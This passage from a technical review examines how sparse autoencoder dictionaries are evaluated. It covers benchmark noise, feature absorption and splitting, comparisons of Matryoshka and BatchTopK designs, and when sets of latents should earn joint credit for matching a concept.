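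Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) later ran both the coverage and reconstruction tests on the chess model with more SAE designs, in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. On both tests, Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as ReLU, TopK, Gated and p-annealed SAEs up to an L0 of 150, and slightly worse above that. (Gated SAEs compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, and p-annealing gradually changes the sparsity penalty to resemble a count of active latents.) Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the decline at high L0 may be due to the chess model's size. Its activation vectors have only 512 dimensions, so 150 active latents is a large number.

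In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) used the same two scores to choose SAEs for a study of illegal moves in Othello. They stress that coverage and reconstruction are different tasks, not two ways of averaging one result. Coverage counts every variable equally and allows a different latent to be chosen for each. Their version of reconstruction pools all squares and positions into one F1, so variables that are present more often have more influence on the score.

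They also point out that coverage in the Othello evaluation has an upper limit. The code divides by 192 variables (64 squares with three possible states each) but doesn't score the 64 variables for blank squares. Coverage therefore can't exceed 128/192, or 0.667, so a reported score of 0.50 is three-quarters of the maximum. The limit is the same for every dictionary, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but it exaggerates the gap between coverage and reconstruction.

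It is unclear whether the limit applies to the 2024 figures. The 2024 paper defines only 128 Othello variables and reports a coverage of 0.99 for the probes, which would be impossible under the limit. If the limit did apply to the SAEs, their best coverage would rise from 0.52 to 0.78, and the gap between coverage and reconstruction would shrink from 0.43 to 0.17.

Differences in L0 can also distort a comparison of designs. With each design's default settings, the dictionaries that Cao and colleagues considered had L0s from 32.5 to 1,808, so they chose one dictionary per design with an L0 between 184 and 260. Even at these similar L0s, reconstruction F1 varied widely across designs, from 0.46 to 0.94.

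### Rankings on known features

A board label such as "knight on f3" may not be a unit that the chess model uses. SynthSAEBench avoids this problem because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose its features themselves. They arranged 10,880 of the 16,384 features in 128 trees. Each root has four children, and this four-way branching continues for three levels. A child can occur only with its parent, and siblings never occur together. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree. The most common features occur in about 40% of inputs and the rarest in about 0.05%. An average input contains 34 features.

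The researchers trained five SAE designs with 4,096 latents each, at L0s from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs had relatively poor reconstruction but the best firing F1, peaking at about 0.88, and the best direction matching (the mean cosine between latents and true features, paired one to one). Their lead shrank at the lowest L0s, apparently because many of their latents almost never fired. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs did about equally well.

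Matching Pursuit SAEs had the opposite profile, with the best reconstruction but poor F1 and direction matching. An ordinary encoder compares the activation vector with all latents at once. Matching Pursuit picks the latent whose direction fits best, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what is left. To see why this reconstructs so well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256, which made the feature directions overlap more. As the overlap grew, the other designs explained less variance, but Matching Pursuit explained more, even though its F1 and direction matching got worse. It apparently used chance overlaps between directions to reduce the error without learning the features. Choosing a design by reconstruction would therefore have favoured one of the worst dictionaries for matching known variables.

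Linear probes trained on the 4,096 most common features reached a mean F1 of 0.974. Part of their lead over the Matryoshka SAEs may come from the scoring. The researchers tuned a separate threshold for each probe but counted a latent as firing whenever its activation was above zero. The probe average also covers a fixed list of features, while the SAE average covers whichever features the latents match.

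The ranking was stable when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations between features, their frequencies or the depth of the trees. It changed only when features varied widely in strength. Standard SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty then had the best direction matching. The wider variation improved direction matching for every design but lowered F1, because a feature that occurs weakly is hard to tell from interference. The researchers don't know why the standard design matched directions best.

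### How L0 trades precision for recall

In every design, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision. Suppose a feature occurs in 100 inputs. At a low L0, its latent fires 80 times, 76 of them correctly, for a precision of 0.95, a recall of 0.76 and an F1 of 0.84. At a higher L0, it fires 150 times, 95 of them correctly. Recall rises to 0.95, precision falls to 0.63, and F1 falls to 0.76.

The second latent may still be the better detector if its false alarms are weak activations. If raising the threshold removes 50 of its 55 false alarms and loses five hits, its F1 becomes 0.92. The first latent can't improve in the same way, because no threshold will recover cases on which it doesn't fire. Fitting a threshold instead of counting every activation above zero therefore changes which dictionary scores better here, from the one with low L0 to the one with high L0.

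Firing F1 and direction matching also disagree when real dictionaries are compared across L0s. David Chanin's May 2026 audit of SAEBench, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, plots both scores for 35 dictionaries trained on SynthSAEBench data, covering five designs at seven L0s each. As L0 rose from 15 to 45, firing F1 fell steadily in four designs and peaked at about 25 to 30 in the fifth, Matryoshka. Direction matching rose slightly or levelled off. For most designs, a researcher choosing by F1 would therefore pick the sparsest dictionary, but one choosing by direction matching would not.

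### What changes when a probe may use more latents?

The audit also tested how well k-sparse probes, which use only $k$ latents, rank these 35 dictionaries. Some probes predicted whether a single feature was present. Others predicted a logical combination of two or three features, such as "feature 12 and feature 123, or feature 1,037". These combinations imitate human labels like "starts with L", which a model may represent as separate features for lowercase and uppercase.

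The table shows how closely the ranking by probe accuracy agreed with the ranking by each true score. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and $-1$ means the reverse order.

| Variable and true score | $k = 1$ | $k = 4$ | $k = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single feature, direction matching | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Single feature, firing F1 | 0.31 | 0.46 | −0.22 |
| Combination, direction matching | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
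| Combination, firing F1 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

For single features, allowing a few extra latents improved agreement with direction matching, but allowing many reduced it. At $k = 16$, nearly every trained dictionary had an accuracy above 0.99, so small differences determined their order, even though their direction matching scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. For combinations, agreement kept improving as $k$ rose, probably because no single latent can represent a combination well and the test stays hard enough to separate the dictionaries. The best $k$ therefore depends on whether the reference variable corresponds to one feature or several, which researchers don't know for a real language model.

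Part of the change across values of $k$ may come from comparing different sets of dictionaries. In its appendices, the audit uses all 35 dictionaries at $k = 16$ but only 15 of them at other values, and the correlations in the table may be based on the same sets.

Probe accuracy follows direction matching more closely than it follows F1, even though probes use only activations. The audit's explanation is that a probe can fit its own threshold, so it doesn't penalize a latent for firing too often. Direction matching doesn't either, but F1 does. Despite this agreement, a dictionary whose decoder adds the wrong directions can rank as high on probe accuracy as an intact one. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE among its latents, probe accuracy with five latents hardly changed (0.857 instead of 0.858).

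The number of latents has an even larger effect in another SAEBench test, spurious correlation removal (SCR). In this test, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male. They then switch off the $N$ latents most associated with the unwanted property and measure how much of the bias disappears. On the synthetic data, SCR scores correlated with direction matching at 0.65 for $N = 10$, $-0.15$ for $N = 100$ and $-0.64$ for $N = 500$, so with 500 latents, dictionaries with better directions tended to score lower. Even with 10, a perfect control dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. The audit advises against using SCR at all.

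### How much of a ranking is noise?

Some apparent reversals are too small to be reliable. To measure the noise in the tests themselves, Chanin ran each one five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary with different random seeds. When a researcher tests two dictionaries once each, their scores have to differ by at least the following amounts before the difference is likely to be real:

| Probing test | $k = 1$ | $k = 5$ |
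|---|---|---|
| SAEBench's original test, 5 data sets | 0.035 | 0.012 |
| Larger version, 113 data sets | 0.004 | 0.008 |

The audit compared two Gemma Scope dictionaries, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. On the original test, the narrower dictionary led by 0.034 at $k = 1$ (0.756 to 0.722) and by 0.019 at $k = 5$ (0.871 to 0.852). One would expect the lead to shrink like this if the wider dictionary splits more variables. But the 0.034 lead is just below the threshold for a reliable difference, and the lead did not shrink on the larger test. The two dictionaries tied there at 0.763 at $k = 1$, and the narrower one led by 0.006 at $k = 5$, which is also within the noise.

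The random seed used in training adds more variation. The audit compared four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in how many nested dictionaries each training step used, and trained each version with three seeds. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably separated the versions, and four of those seven measured basic properties such as reconstruction error. When the original probing test used one latent, a different version scored best for each seed.

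In the same group of similar SAEs, the rankings at $k = 1$ and $k = 10$ had a correlation of $-0.4$, so the order partly reversed between the two. This is weak evidence that the credit rule matters, because it comes from only four dictionaries and one seed. Two unrelated rankings of four items have a correlation of $-0.4$ or lower 9 times in 24, or 38% of the time, so the result is compatible with chance.

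The rankings by reconstruction error and by probing differed more consistently. The version with one sampled nested dictionary per step had lower reconstruction error, while the version with two scored higher on the larger probing test at $k = 5$. Both differences were small but held for all three seeds.

The measures agreed more when the SAEs were very different. For two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs trained for much longer, the measures' rankings had a mean correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the four similar versions. A benchmark is therefore more reliable for choosing between designs than for adjusting a single design.

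### Why Matryoshka leads on absorption

Matryoshka SAEs have their largest advantage on tests that penalise absorption. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, with four smaller dictionaries nested inside, the smallest of which had 2,048 latents. At an L0 of 40, they compared these SAEs with BatchTopK SAEs of the same width:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
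| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Main latents per letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The toy case from the absorption proof shows why nesting helps. The parent occurs alone in 20% of inputs and with the child in another 5%. Suppose that the smallest dictionary contains only the parent latent. If that latent stays silent when both features are present, the small dictionary outputs nothing and its squared error on those inputs is 2. If the latent fires, the error is 1. Full absorption therefore adds $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$ to the small dictionary's expected error. It saves $0.05\lambda$ in activity penalty in each of the two losses, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, so it pays only if

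$$2 \times 0.05\,\lambda > 0.05, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \lambda > 0.5.$$

Without nesting, absorption lowers the loss for any $\lambda$ above zero. Slight absorption still lowers the nested loss, because the error grows with $\delta^2$ while the penalty falls in proportion to $\delta$.

Bussmann and colleagues saw the same contrast in a model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words and names. In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and a general latent that still fired on the name.

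Karvonen and colleagues found a similar advantage in SAEBench. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of its eight measures, particularly at L0s between 40 and 200, and their advantage grew with width. The five were absorption, single-latent probing, SCR, a related test called targeted probe perturbation, and RAVEL, which tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city without altering others. The later audit found SCR and targeted probe perturbation unreliable, which weakens part of this evidence. It did not test the absorption measure, because that measure is meant to diagnose one specific fault, not to assess overall quality.

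The advantage may also depend on the language model and the variable. In Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 experiments, Matryoshka sometimes ranked worst on first letters but best on concept families.

### What less absorption costs

At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAEs explained two percentage points less variance than the BatchTopK SAEs, and they took about 50% longer to train than a standard SAE. The lost variance had little effect at larger L0s, where the language model's predictions were about equally good with either design's reconstructions in place of its activations.

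Bussmann and colleagues also trained several variants to see how far they could move the balance:

| Change to the Matryoshka SAE | Absorption | Cost or benefit elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Give more weight to the full dictionary | More | Model predictions about as good as with BatchTopK |
| Use three nested dictionaries instead of five | More | Better model predictions |
| Use ten nested dictionaries | Slightly less | Clearly worse model predictions and less interpretable latents |
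| Stop larger dictionaries from influencing smaller ones | Less at low L0 | Worse model predictions and probing |

In the last row's measurements, the variant beat the normal Matryoshka SAE on absorption at low L0 but did worse on probing, so less absorption doesn't guarantee that latents match labelled concepts better. A plausible weakness of the variant is that its smaller dictionaries get no training signal from the larger ones.

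*Tree SAE* builds the parent-child structure into the SAE itself. It also sets a minimum F1 of 0.4 for letter latents, which could affect a comparison of designs. If a dictionary represents ten letters poorly, dropping them leaves an average over the 16 easier letters, while scoring them as zero lowers the average. Two designs are comparable on splitting or absorption only if their scores cover the same letters.

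### Measured and expected reversals

Few studies have changed only the number of latents that can receive credit and found that a different dictionary scored best. In the clearest example, by Klotz and colleagues, wider JumpReLU dictionaries for bird images scored higher with joint matching and lower with single latents. Rankings by SCR also reversed when only the number of latents changed, but SCR measures the effect of removing latents, not how well they match a label. Other reversals involved a different change, such as comparing directions instead of firings, or concept families instead of letters.

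It is less clear that joint credit would change the ranking of designs. It might help BatchTopK catch up with Matryoshka, because BatchTopK seems to spread first letters over more latents. The single-latent probing that favoured Matryoshka can't test this. The chess results are a closer test because they include both kinds of credit, but Matryoshka did not stand out under either.

The absorption rates allow a rough estimate. Suppose that, for a letter with 100 words, the main latents of a BatchTopK SAE cover 51 words and word latents cover the rest, three words each, while a single Matryoshka latent covers 95. If neither dictionary has false alarms, the F1 scores are 0.68 for the main BatchTopK latents and 0.97 for the Matryoshka latent. Adding five word latents raises BatchTopK's coverage to 66 words and its F1 to 0.80, which is still well behind. BatchTopK needs 15 word latents to cover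 more words than the Matryoshka latent, and by then the pool is close to a lookup table.

False positives from the Matryoshka latent would make it easier for BatchTopK to overtake Matryoshka. The smallest nested dictionary is narrow, and narrow dictionaries tend to mix correlated features. If the Matryoshka latent also fired on 15 words that start with other letters, its F1 would fall to 0.90, and combining it with more latents by OR could not remove those errors. BatchTopK would then overtake it with 11 word latents, at an F1 of 0.91. If the rule allowed only five extra latents, Matryoshka would stay ahead, so the ranking would still depend on how many latents the rule allows.

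## When should a shared match earn credit?

The limit on how many word latents can count towards a letter needs a justification, because an evaluator who allows five may choose a different dictionary from one who allows eleven. Chanin and colleagues set the limit where gaps look arbitrary. On this view, the lowercase and uppercase L latents deserve joint credit, but the "starts with S" latent should lose credit for skipping "short", because nobody could foresee that exception.

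But what a person can foresee depends on the available tools. Absorption makes a latent's encoder and decoder directions differ, and Chanin and colleagues suggest using this mismatch to detect absorption, or to map which concepts contain which others. They warn that the mismatch can have other causes. If the method worked reliably, the exceptions would no longer be hidden, but a user would still have to keep a list of them that follows no rule.

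### Is any level of detail correct?

Penalising a split assumes that the unsplit variable is the right unit. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether SAEs find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

To test completeness, they moved latents from a wider SAE into a narrower one, which they call stitching. If adding a latent lowers the narrower SAE's reconstruction error, it supplies something that was missing. If the error rises, the SAE now represents the same thing twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they used a shortcut for SAEs trained on GPT-2 small. A latent with decoder direction $d_i$ counts as novel if

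$$\max_j \cos(d_i, d_j') < 0.7,$$

where the $d_j'$ are the decoder directions of the narrower SAE.

By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were novel compared with an SAE half as wide. One responded to "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the closest latent in the narrower SAE was only about 0.3. Adding the novel latents to the narrower SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, roughly half of the difference in error between the two SAEs. A low score for "make sure" in the narrower SAE would therefore probably be a real miss. The other latents mostly represented the same information as existing ones in finer detail, and replacing the existing ones with them usually reduced the number of active latents.

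Some of the finer latents resembled several latents in the narrower SAE, which splitting alone doesn't explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with just one. If "blue" is the reference variable and the shapes are equally common, the best single latent in the larger dictionary has an F1 of 0.5, while an OR of the three blue latents has an F1 of 1.

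The researchers tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a wide GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to rebuild each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with E. Absorption would produce that last part, since a latent for a single word would have taken over the direction of its first letter. The latent for rugby also had a part for words starting with R.

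A language model given only the descriptions of the parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The other four options were random latents, which made the test fairly easy. The meta-SAE left 45% of the variance in the decoder directions unexplained, and because it also has a sparsity constraint, its parts may be combinations too. The experiment is good evidence that wide dictionaries contain combined latents, but weak evidence that the parts are basic.

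Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a sparse autoencoder's width to suit the task. This weakens the case for treating every split as an error, but it doesn't imply that every set of latents that adds up to a label deserves credit.

### Conditions for crediting several latents

**The set can be identified without the test labels.** If an evaluator uses the labels to choose which latents belong together, a perfect score may reflect the labels more than the dictionary. The evaluator could instead list the expected parts beforehand, such as uppercase and lowercase, or use a narrower dictionary to define the group. Stitching does the latter by linking latents whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7 and treating each connected cluster as a group.

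This can link too many latents or too few. In the colour example, suppose each combined latent points equally along its colour and shape directions, which are at right angles. Its cosine with each is then 0.707, just above the threshold, so the links join all fifteen latents into one group that is useless for finding "blue". With a threshold of 0.71, there would be no links. The "short" latent would never join the S group, because its cosine with the S probe is only 0.12.

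**The gain holds on new data.** A search through thousands of latents will find some that fit the chosen examples by luck, so the set must also work on examples not used in the search, which for a letter means new words. Suppose that a main latent covers 70 of 100 S-tokens and that ten word latents cover three each, all without false alarms. An evaluator divides the words into two halves, each with 35 tokens covered by the main latent and 15 covered by five of the word latents. A set chosen on the first half has an F1 of 1 there but only 0.82 on the second half, the same as the main latent alone.

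The evaluator would be right to deny that set credit, but the set's failure wouldn't mean that the dictionary has lost the letter in the second half, because the other five word latents still represent it. The test can also be too lenient. A latent for tennis will still pass as a latent for "sports ball" on new photographs if balls and tennis appear together in those too.

**The gain from adding latents exceeds the gain in an untrained dictionary of equal width.** A set of latents has more ways to fit the labels by chance than a single latent does. Suppose that going from one latent to three raises F1 from 0.50 to 0.60 in a trained dictionary and from 0.10 to 0.18 in an untrained one. Both of the trained dictionary's scores are far above chance, but its gain of 0.10 is only 0.02 more than the untrained dictionary's gain of 0.08.

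This comparison can't detect a set of latents that acts as a lookup table for individual words. A stricter control keeps the trained dictionary but groups words at random, with as many tokens in each random group as in the real group. If the search finds sets of latents that match the random groups equally well, the high score for the letter shows only that the dictionary can tell words apart.

**The latents causally carry the variable.** A set of latents can match a label because it tracks something that correlates with the variable. The evaluator should switch the latents off, both separately and together, to test whether the model relies on them. Suppose that switching off three latents together lowers the model's preference for the right answer by 6. If switching off the first one alone also lowers it by 6, the other two should get no credit. If no single latent has an effect when switched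 off alone, the three may compensate for one another, and testing them only one at a time would wrongly disqualify them all.

This condition is too strict for some uses. A latent can reliably detect a property that the model doesn't use in the tested task, and that latent works just as well for someone who only wants to detect the property.

**The set is small.** A person has to check every member, and large sets are more likely to fit by chance. But whether one short description covers the set is a better test than its size. Klotz and colleagues treat a set of more than ten latents as a warning sign, yet a dictionary with one clean latent for each month needs twelve for "month", and a person can describe that set in three words. The ten or more latents for position in the name-completion task have no such description. A limit of ten could therefore reject the month latents and accept the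 position latents.

### When several variables share a latent

Klotz and colleagues take a latent shared by several attributes as a sign that it mixes concepts when each attribute may have only one latent. If an attribute may have several, a shared latent can represent something the attributes really have in common, such as the yellow in several bird attributes. Crediting that latent properly needs a rule that can require two latents to fire together. Under their OR rule, a yellow latent earns credit for "yellow throat" only to the extent that birds with any yellow tend to have yellow throats.

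A high score on a joint label doesn't show whether a latent represents something the attributes share or just a mixture of them. If a latent fires on every bird with a yellow throat or a hooked bill and on no others, its F1 for "yellow throat or hooked bill" is 1, although the two attributes are unrelated. A better test uses an attribute outside the joint label. A latent for yellow should also fire on birds with yellow wings, but we wouldn't expect this of a latent that mixes throats and bills.

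The "blue square" latent partly matches both "blue" and "square", but it does not fire on blue circles or red squares. An evaluator can recognise such a combination by testing inputs that have only one of the two properties. The latent has a clear meaning, so it should earn credit for "blue square" if that is on the list, and at most partial credit for "blue".

Overlapping labels make these cases harder to tell apart. A bird's crown is part of its head, so a latent for yellow crowns will partly match "yellow head" without mixing concepts. When labels are nested, firings may not distinguish the cases. A latent that represents only the word "short" fires on the same inputs as one that has also absorbed "starts with S", so any score based on firings is the same for both. Telling them apart requires checking the decoder direction or running an ablation.

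A list of labels can also make a coherent latent look like a mixture. The latent for "assistance" and "help" that had absorbed both A and H appears to combine two unrelated variables when the labels are first letters. But it represents a single meaning, and it absorbed both letters because the words for that meaning start with them. Before treating a shared latent as a fault, an evaluator should therefore check whether a variable missing from the list would explain it.

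A latent might also fire weakly for one concept and strongly for another, so that two thresholds would separate them. Klotz and colleagues count any activation above zero, intending to penalise such latents because they consider separation by strength alone insufficient. Someone who reads the activation strengths could still use the latent to tell the concepts apart.

### What the match is for

A monitor for an unwanted behaviour has to catch as many cases as possible, so a gap in the main latent is serious and extra latents can help. But absorbing latents also bring false alarms, because they often fire on words without the absorbed letter. Suppose a main latent catches 70 of 100 cases without false alarms, and absorbing latents catch the other 30 but add 30 false alarms. Including them raises recall from 0.70 to 1 but lowers precision from 1 to 0.77, so F1 rises only from 0.82 to 0.87.

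A linear probe is also an obvious alternative for monitoring a known behaviour. Mueller and colleagues found that linear probes matched their labelled concepts much better than SAE latents did, except when two concepts were almost perfectly correlated in the training data. They recommend supervised methods when researchers know in advance what they want to find. A set of latents used for monitoring should therefore be compared with a probe as well as with the best single latent.

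A latent that matches a concept well may not have the selective effects that steering requires. Mueller and colleagues cite Arad and colleagues' finding that the latents that detect a concept in the input hardly overlap with those that control it in the output. The decoder directions show why absorbing latents are poor controls. The main S latent (cosine 0.52 with the S direction) adds about 1.6 units in other directions for each unit it adds along S, while the "short" latent (cosine 0.12) adds about 8.3. A researcher who uses the "short" latent to promote S will mostly promote "short".

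Credit for steering should also go to individual variables rather than to a whole dictionary. In the sparse shift autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, the best latent had a selectivity of 0.80, more than twice the average.

A circuit description should have few parts. Absorption can make a general circuit longer by adding a part for every exceptional word. But it can make the circuit for a single prompt look simpler, because one latent supplies both the identity of a word such as "short" and its first letter.

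A search for unknown concepts has no labels, so a set of latents can't earn credit by matching them. The test is whether a person can name the latents. Narrow latents are useful here, and the "make sure" latent is a gain even though it would add nothing to a score for a broader variable. Leask and colleagues also found that no width was best for every labelled concept. When they limited a probe to one latent, the effect of width on accuracy varied by dataset.

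### Would the set survive retraining?

If a set belongs to one training run only, crediting it says little about how the language model organises the variable. Estimates of how many latents recur differ widely, partly because the studies ask different questions:

| Study | SAEs compared | What counts as a match | Latents matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2, equal width | Decoder cosine above 0.7 | 94% |
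| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, different random seeds | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | About 75% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, 50 million training tokens against 500 million | Strict one-to-one match | 29% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, 5 million training tokens against 500 million | Strict one-to-one match | 2% |

The second row comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), a study of 96 TopK SAEs trained identically except for their random seed. The average was 75%, but many latents reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. Whether a whole set recurs therefore depends more on its individual latents than on their average recurrence rate. If reappearances are independent, five latents that each recur in at least 95% of runs will all recur together in at least 77%. Replacing one with a latent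 that recurs in at most 5% of runs lowers that to 5% or less.

The unstable latents tended to respond to punctuation, capitalisation and fragments of words, while latents for single words and broader concepts were often stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched latents off, the stable ones had a much larger effect on reconstruction and on the model's predictions, even with four times as many unstable ones switched off to make up for their lower frequency. Latents for prefixes such as "st" may therefore be less reliable members of a set than latents for whole words, although the study didn't test sets matched to labels.

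When an unstable latent disappears, the space it helped to span may remain. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different runs spanned similar regions of activation space. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a survey of hypotheses about representations, notes that reordering and rescaling latents are the only changes that leave an SAE's output exactly the same, but that a group of latents that fire together can also change in other ways that leave the output approximately the same. Different runs could therefore divide the same region differently.

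This gives limited support for crediting a set. The shared region had an effective dimension of roughly 60% of the whole space, so it would contain much of almost any direction. A probe might recover the variable from it in every run, but an OR of particular latents would not carry over between runs.

Benchmark scores can also stay similar when most latents don't match. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data and ran the SAEBench tests. With 5 million tokens, single-latent accuracy was still close to that of the 500-million-token reference, although only 2% of latents had a strict match. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two SAEs will converge on the same latents with more data if, among other conditions, the training objective has only one best dictionary, ignoring the order of its latents. If several dictionaries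 are equally good, more data won't necessarily determine which one training finds.

A close match between decoder directions does not show that a latent still has the same function. The "short" latent has a cosine of 0.993 with a version of itself without the S direction. A retrained SAE could contain that version and an S latent that fires on "short", yet a comparison of decoder directions would show no important change.

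Comparing firings would reveal the change in the S latent. Suvorikova and colleagues also show why firings matter for causal claims. If the effect of each latent on the output is approximately linear, with the same slope for every input, the similarity between two latents' effects is

$$s_{\text{causal}} = \rho_{\text{act}} \times \cos(Jd_j, Jd_k),$$

where $\rho_{\text{act}}$ measures how strongly they fire together and $J$ converts a change in activations into a change in output. Two latents with identical decoder directions but a $\rho_{\text{act}}$ of 0.3 therefore have a causal similarity of only 0.3.

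A match may also be nearly complete in one direction and only partial in the other. In two small SAEs trained on children's stories, Suvorikova and colleagues found a pair of latents that both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". When they matched the whole dictionaries by how strongly latents fire together, 98.75% of the first latent's squared activation went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second's total. The second latent seems to cover most of what the first does, and much more. A yes-or-no verdict on whether the latent survived would hide this difference. The researchers measured these percentages only on family-themed stories, so they may not hold for other text.

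### Would it survive a small change of input?

A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so a set of latents that represents "shovel" should stay active when "yellow" is added. *Beyond a Bag of Features* tests this for all the latents active on a noun. It uses 200 sequences of prompts, each of which starts with a sentence such as "This is a shovel" and then adds suitable adjectives, up to five. Typically, 20% to 60% of the latents originally active on the noun switched off, and the share grew with the number of adjectives.

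Absorption could cause some of these losses if a latent for the more specific phrase took over. But Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, showed much the same pattern. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, the main model studied, about 60% of the latents that switched off had been active at an earlier layer. Most of those were close to zero at the noun, not strongly suppressed. Some of the information may therefore remain available to the model even though the latent no longer fires at the position the evaluator checks.

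A credited set is less affected by latents switching off when its members overlap. Suppose each active latent has a 40% chance of switching off, independently of the others. If a clean split has only one member active on a given noun, the set has no active members 40% of the time. If three members are active on the same noun, all three switch off only 6.4% of the time, so the redundant set is more robust, although the clean split is easier to read.

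The study did not select latents that matched a label, and latents that do match one may be more stable than the rest. Klotz and colleagues did test credited sets, using image edits, and some sets switched on or off when the edit was meant to change only an unrelated attribute. An evaluator could run the same check on text by adding words that leave the variable unchanged and counting how often the credited set switches off.
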